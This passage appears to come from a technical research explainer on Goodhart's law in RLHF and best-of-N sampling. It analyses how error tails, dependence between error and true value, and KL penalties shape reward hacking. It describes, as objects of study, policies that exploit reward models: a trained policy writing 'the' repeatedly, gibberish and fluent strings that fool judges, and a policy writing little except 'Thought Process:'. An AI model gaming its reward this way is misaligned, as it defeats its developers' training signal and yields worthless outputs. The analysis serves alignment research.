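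These policies can raise the average score without limit, but they gain almost nothing in true value if true value has a light tail. Multiplying the probability of each value v by e^(sv), for some s, raises the average of a light-tailed quantity with the least KL divergence, and even then the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain at divergence D is σ√(2D), which is 0.017σ at 0.00015 nats. This result does not require the error and the true value to be independent.

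The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed KL penalty, it is more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, and true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then keep raising its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and quality may fall as a result.

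They produced this kind of failure artificially in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often a response contained the word "the". Training used an adaptive KL penalty with a target of 0.5. The policy first wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often, then text consisting largely of that word, and the score passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this. The experiment confirms that training can exploit a heavy-tailed error, but it does not show that real reward models have one.

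El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of the proxy's error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. The policies in the proof by Kwa and colleagues illustrate the weak form, because their true value does not improve.

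### What a light tail allows

If the error X is light-tailed and independent of true value V, optimization can keep raising V. The ideal RLHF policy multiplies the probability of each response by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because X and V are independent, the error factor does not change the distribution of V. The policy therefore favors high V as strongly as it would without error, and more strongly as β shrinks. For example, if V and X are both Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then β = 0.1 raises the average of each by 10, at a KL divergence of 100 nats.

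Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for all light tails, but it needs a stronger condition. The argument works for tails that fall faster than every exponential, such as Gaussian tails. For an exponential error with mean 1, the total that normalizes the probabilities is infinite when β is 1 or less, so there is no ideal solution at those values.

They also proved results for a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only responses that score above a threshold. If the error X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V of these responses returns to its level before selection as the threshold rises. This is because an extremely high score V + X is most likely due to a huge X alone, which is no evidence about V. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, each extra point of error eventually becomes so improbable that a higher V is the more likely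 explanation for a higher score, and the average V grows without limit.

Gui and colleagues analyzed the case between these two, for true values with a maximum. Suppose a policy answers 30 percent of questions correctly, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reward model adds independent noise. With enough samples, best-of-N reaches 100 percent accuracy if the noise is Gaussian and falls back to 30 percent if it is heavy-tailed. With Laplace noise, which has exponential tails, accuracy levels off in between. If the noise has a scale of 1, a very high score multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, which raises accuracy to about 54 percent.

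These results describe the limit as N grows, and the values of N used in practice may be far from it. Gui and colleagues simulated Student's t noise, which is always heavy-tailed but becomes closer to Gaussian as its degrees of freedom increase. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, best-of-N got worse before N reached 512. With 30, it was still improving at 512. A heavy tail can therefore be harmless at any N a developer would use.

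### When the error depends on true value

Light-tailed error does not guarantee good results if the error depends on the true value, V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model looks harmless because its error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V.

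A response can now score 6 or more in two ways. V can be at least 6 with no error, which has a probability of about one in a billion, or V can be mediocre and the error large, which has a probability of about 1.3 in 1,000. The second case is over a million times more common, so almost all responses selected for high scores are mediocre.

The average V of the selected responses tends to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say. Within the mediocre range, a response with V = 1 needs 1 point less error to pass the threshold than one with V = 0, and this advantage matters more as the threshold rises. The average is about 0.4 at a threshold of 6 and approaches 1 at higher thresholds. Their conclusion still holds, because with independent error the average would have grown without limit.

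Dependence between error and true value can also make selection worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues proved that if the error is Gaussian and its standard deviation depends on true value, best-of-N eventually picks responses from the true-value level where scores are noisiest. This happens because the probability of a very high score depends much more on the Gaussian's standard deviation than on its mean. In simulations where the worst responses had the noisiest scores, the true value of the selected responses clearly declined by N = 512 in four of six cases. In one of those four, the reward model still ranked 82.8 percent of pairs correctly.

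Dependence between the error and the true goal can do even more harm when the error has a heavy tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example where the true goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the errors are larger when the goal is smaller. Over all outcomes, the chance of an error above x is 1/x. Among outcomes with errors above 100, the goal averages only 0.01, close to its minimum of zero.

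Error and true value are almost certainly dependent in real reward models. Any worthless text that gets an ordinary score has a large positive error. A reward model that gave every text the same score would have errors equal to a constant minus the true value. A comment under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* concludes that in practice, results depend mostly on the quality of the outcomes with extremely high errors. If those outcomes are gibberish, they are worthless.

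The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed, yet OpenAI researchers saw true quality fall under strong optimization. The main explanation Kwa and colleagues offer is again dependence between error and true quality. They suggest that policies optimized for high error may activate features of the reward model that people dislike.

### What a string costs in KL divergence

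Whether a policy can profit from one particular string depends on how improbable the string is. Suppose the starting policy writes it with probability e^(−L). A new policy writes it a fraction a of the time and otherwise behaves as before. If a is much larger than e^(−L), the KL divergence is

D ≈ a · ln(a / e^(−L)) + (1 − a) · ln(1 − a)

The second term lies between −a and 0. Without it, the cost is approximately

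D ≈ a(L + ln a)

The average score rises by a times the string's lead over ordinary text.

Kwa and colleagues did this calculation for the string that their gradient search found on Starling 7B-alpha. It has an L of about 1,340 nats and scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for Llama 2-chat. If a policy uses it 1 percent of the time, the cost is

0.01 × (1,339.70 − 4.61) = 13.35 nats

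and the gain is

0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0190 points

The paper shows the same subtraction but gives the result as 0.02571, which matches adding the two scores. The chat model's average is probably missing a minus sign. If that average was −0.3329, the gain of 0.0257 is right and the string's lead is 2.57 points, not 1.90.

In both cases, using the string raises a policy's average score less than writing only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of its ordinary texts, which takes the same 13.35 nats. If the scores of ordinary texts are Gaussian, that selection raises the average by nearly 5 standard deviations.

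The table compares this string with two others. The first is the gibberish on the Skywork model. Nobody has published its real figure, so the table uses an assumed 10 nats per token, which is plausible because the Starling string averaged 10.1. The second is a hypothetical universal string of three tokens with a perplexity of 10, which is within the range of 1 to 100 that Li and colleagues report for the fluent strings that fool yes-or-no judges.

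| String | Cost if always used (L) | Cost if used 1% of the time | Lead over comparison text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling string, 133 tokens | 1,340 nats | 13.35 nats | 1.9 points |
| Skywork gibberish, 2,048 tokens | 20,480 nats (assumed) | 205 nats | 26.3 points |
| Fluent universal string, 3 tokens | 6.9 nats | 0.02 nats | at most 1 |

A point on Starling, a point on Skywork and a judge's "yes" are different units, so the leads can't be compared. Nats are the same unit for every string, and the gibberish requires about 3,000 times as many as the fluent string.

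A KL penalty of weight β subtracts βL from the reward for always writing a string. At β = 0.01, the penalty for the gibberish would be about 205 points, far more than its lead of 26.3. Always writing the gibberish would give a net gain only if β were below about 0.0013. If a judge's "yes" gives a reward 0.9 higher than an ordinary answer gets, always writing the fluent string gives a net gain at any β below 0.13.

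The figure for the gibberish could be much too high. Language models readily continue repeated patterns, so a string that keeps using the same few tokens may become easy to predict after its beginning. A policy can also spread its probability over many high-scoring strings, and the true penalty depends on their combined probability. But even at 1 nat per token, the total for the gibberish would be 2,048 nats, a penalty of about 20 points at β = 0.01.

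Training without a KL penalty removes this obstacle, and Zhang and colleagues used none. In their experiment, a program replaced the tokens the policy wrote, so a penalty on the policy's divergence from its starting point would not have measured how improbable the gibberish is for an ordinary policy. Even without a penalty, an ordinary policy would have to reach the gibberish through intermediate texts that it does write and that score progressively higher.

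### Scores with a maximum

A judge that answers yes or no cannot have a heavy-tailed error, because the error is never larger than 1. The construction that gives unlimited reward at almost no KL divergence is therefore impossible. Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in the average verdict to √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence in nats, so a policy within 0.0002 nats of its starting point can gain at most 0.01.

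This limit gives little protection in practice. A correct answer earns only 1, so an error of 1 is enough to make a worthless string score as well as a perfect solution. If the string is fluent, ordinary training easily allows the few nats needed to write it all the time, as happened with the policy that learned to write little except "Thought Process:".

The same judge can do much less damage under best-of-N. Suppose a policy is right 20 percent of the time, and the judge accepts every correct answer and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Correct accepted answers then make up 20 percent of the total, and wrong accepted answers make up 8 percent. With many samples, choosing at random among the accepted answers gives an accuracy of 71 percent, and a larger N does not reduce it. If training teaches the policy to write a string that the judge always accepts, accuracy falls to zero. The judge's error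 is equally light-tailed in both cases, but training has changed which responses the judge scores.

### Rescaling the scores

Any transformation that keeps scores in the same order doesn't change which response best-of-N selects, but it can turn a light tail into a heavy one. For example, if Z is a standard Gaussian score, the chance that Z³ exceeds x falls roughly as e^(−x^(2/3)/2), which is slower than any exponential, so the cubed scores are heavy-tailed. Conversely, the logarithm of a Pareto score is exponential and so light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a power transformation of this kind to create a heavy-tailed reward for its training experiments.

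This is consistent with the theorems in which a heavy tail ruins selection, because those theorems assume that the score is the sum of the true value and an independent error. If the original scores meet that assumption, the cubed scores generally do not, because cubing magnifies the same error more when the true value is high. The tail of the error predicts the effect of selection only on a scale where the error is independent of the true value.

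The size of an extreme score matters in training with a KL penalty, but not in best-of-n sampling. Suppose a policy writes a worthless string once in a million responses, and the string always gets the highest score. Best-of-1,000 sampling picks it about 0.1 percent of the time, whether it leads the other responses by 1 point or by 100,000. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, the ideal trained policy hardly ever writes the string if it leads by 1 point, but writes it most of the time if it leads by more than about 13.8 points.

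The Bradley-Terry formula gives scores a natural scale by linking score gaps to people's choices, but only for small gaps. A gap of 13.8 points corresponds to odds of about a million to one and a gap of 26.3 to about 260 billion to one, and no experiment with human raters could tell these odds apart. The scale is therefore least certain at the extreme scores where the tail lies.

Developers can make the score distribution light-tailed by clipping the scores, as is common when training agents on Atari games. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can cause other errors when true value is heavy-tailed. In their example, a trading program with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

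### Best-of-N on real outputs

Because best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the scores, Gui and colleagues describe a reward model by a curve Q(u), the average true value of responses at score percentile u. The expected true value of the chosen response is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weight shifts towards the top of the curve. At N = 64, about half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. Best-of-N can get worse with more samples only if the curve falls somewhere.

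They looked for such falls in public data with 32 responses per prompt from four policies, on five tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. For each of 13 reward models on each task, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average for all 32. The top four were less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

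Some of these failures were large. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With three other reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was worse than choosing one at random, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these was Starling-7B (16.5 points), apparently the model whose scores on chat text looked Gaussian to Kwa and colleagues. Even if those scores are light-tailed, that did not prevent the model from scoring wrong programs above correct ones.

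Gui and colleagues also tested what predicts these failures. They used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N and the other half to test whether it helped. Their measure of the top four responses predicted when the limit would help with an AUC of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well (0.972). A measure of the spread of the scores' upper tail, which ignores correctness, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than chance. These figures are uncertain because the limit helped in only nine of 130 tests, but they don't support using the shape of the score distribution as a warning sign.

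A pool of 32 responses reaches only 3.5 nats, so rarer failures could have escaped notice. In a separate test, Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and found no clear decline in accuracy when the models saw both question and answer. When one model scored answers to the harder problems without seeing the questions, accuracy fell by 6 points between N = 4 and N = 256. The decline was no longer clear when they masked the question but kept the usual format, so the change in format may have caused the decline.

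Hsu and colleagues found more failures with older reward models and larger samples. They selected among answers that small language models gave to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with N up to 1,024. As N grew, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell, while the reward score kept rising.

The largest samples come from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six recent reward models, including both Skywork models from the gibberish experiment, to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They treat best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one.

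Wrong responses can win this contest even if all scores are Gaussian. If correct responses have a higher mean but wrong ones have a larger standard deviation, the best wrong response catches up at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) responses. The result is very sensitive to the standard deviations. On grade-school problems, the Qwen version of the Skywork model gave correct answers a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2, and wrong answers a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5. If these figures described a single problem, n* would be about 120. For the Llama version, the means were 11 and 5.7 and the variances 22 and 28, which gives an n* of about 10¹⁷.

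In about 71 percent of cases, correct responses had a higher mean score and a smaller variance than wrong ones. The formula therefore predicts that best-of-N will eventually fail on most problems. Yet overall accuracy kept rising up to N = 8,192 for all four reward models with published figures. With the Qwen version of the Skywork model, it rose from 33.5 percent at N = 32 to 39.5 percent at N = 8,192. Accuracy fell from 15.7 to 4.9 percent on the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, but they may have chosen those problems because accuracy fell.

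The n* for many of these problems may be too large to reach. The formula may also exaggerate the danger, because a large variance can come from very low scores, and answers with those scores are never selected. On the grade-school problems, the wrong answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models. The formula assumes symmetric distributions, so it treats this low-side spread as if it also produced high scores.
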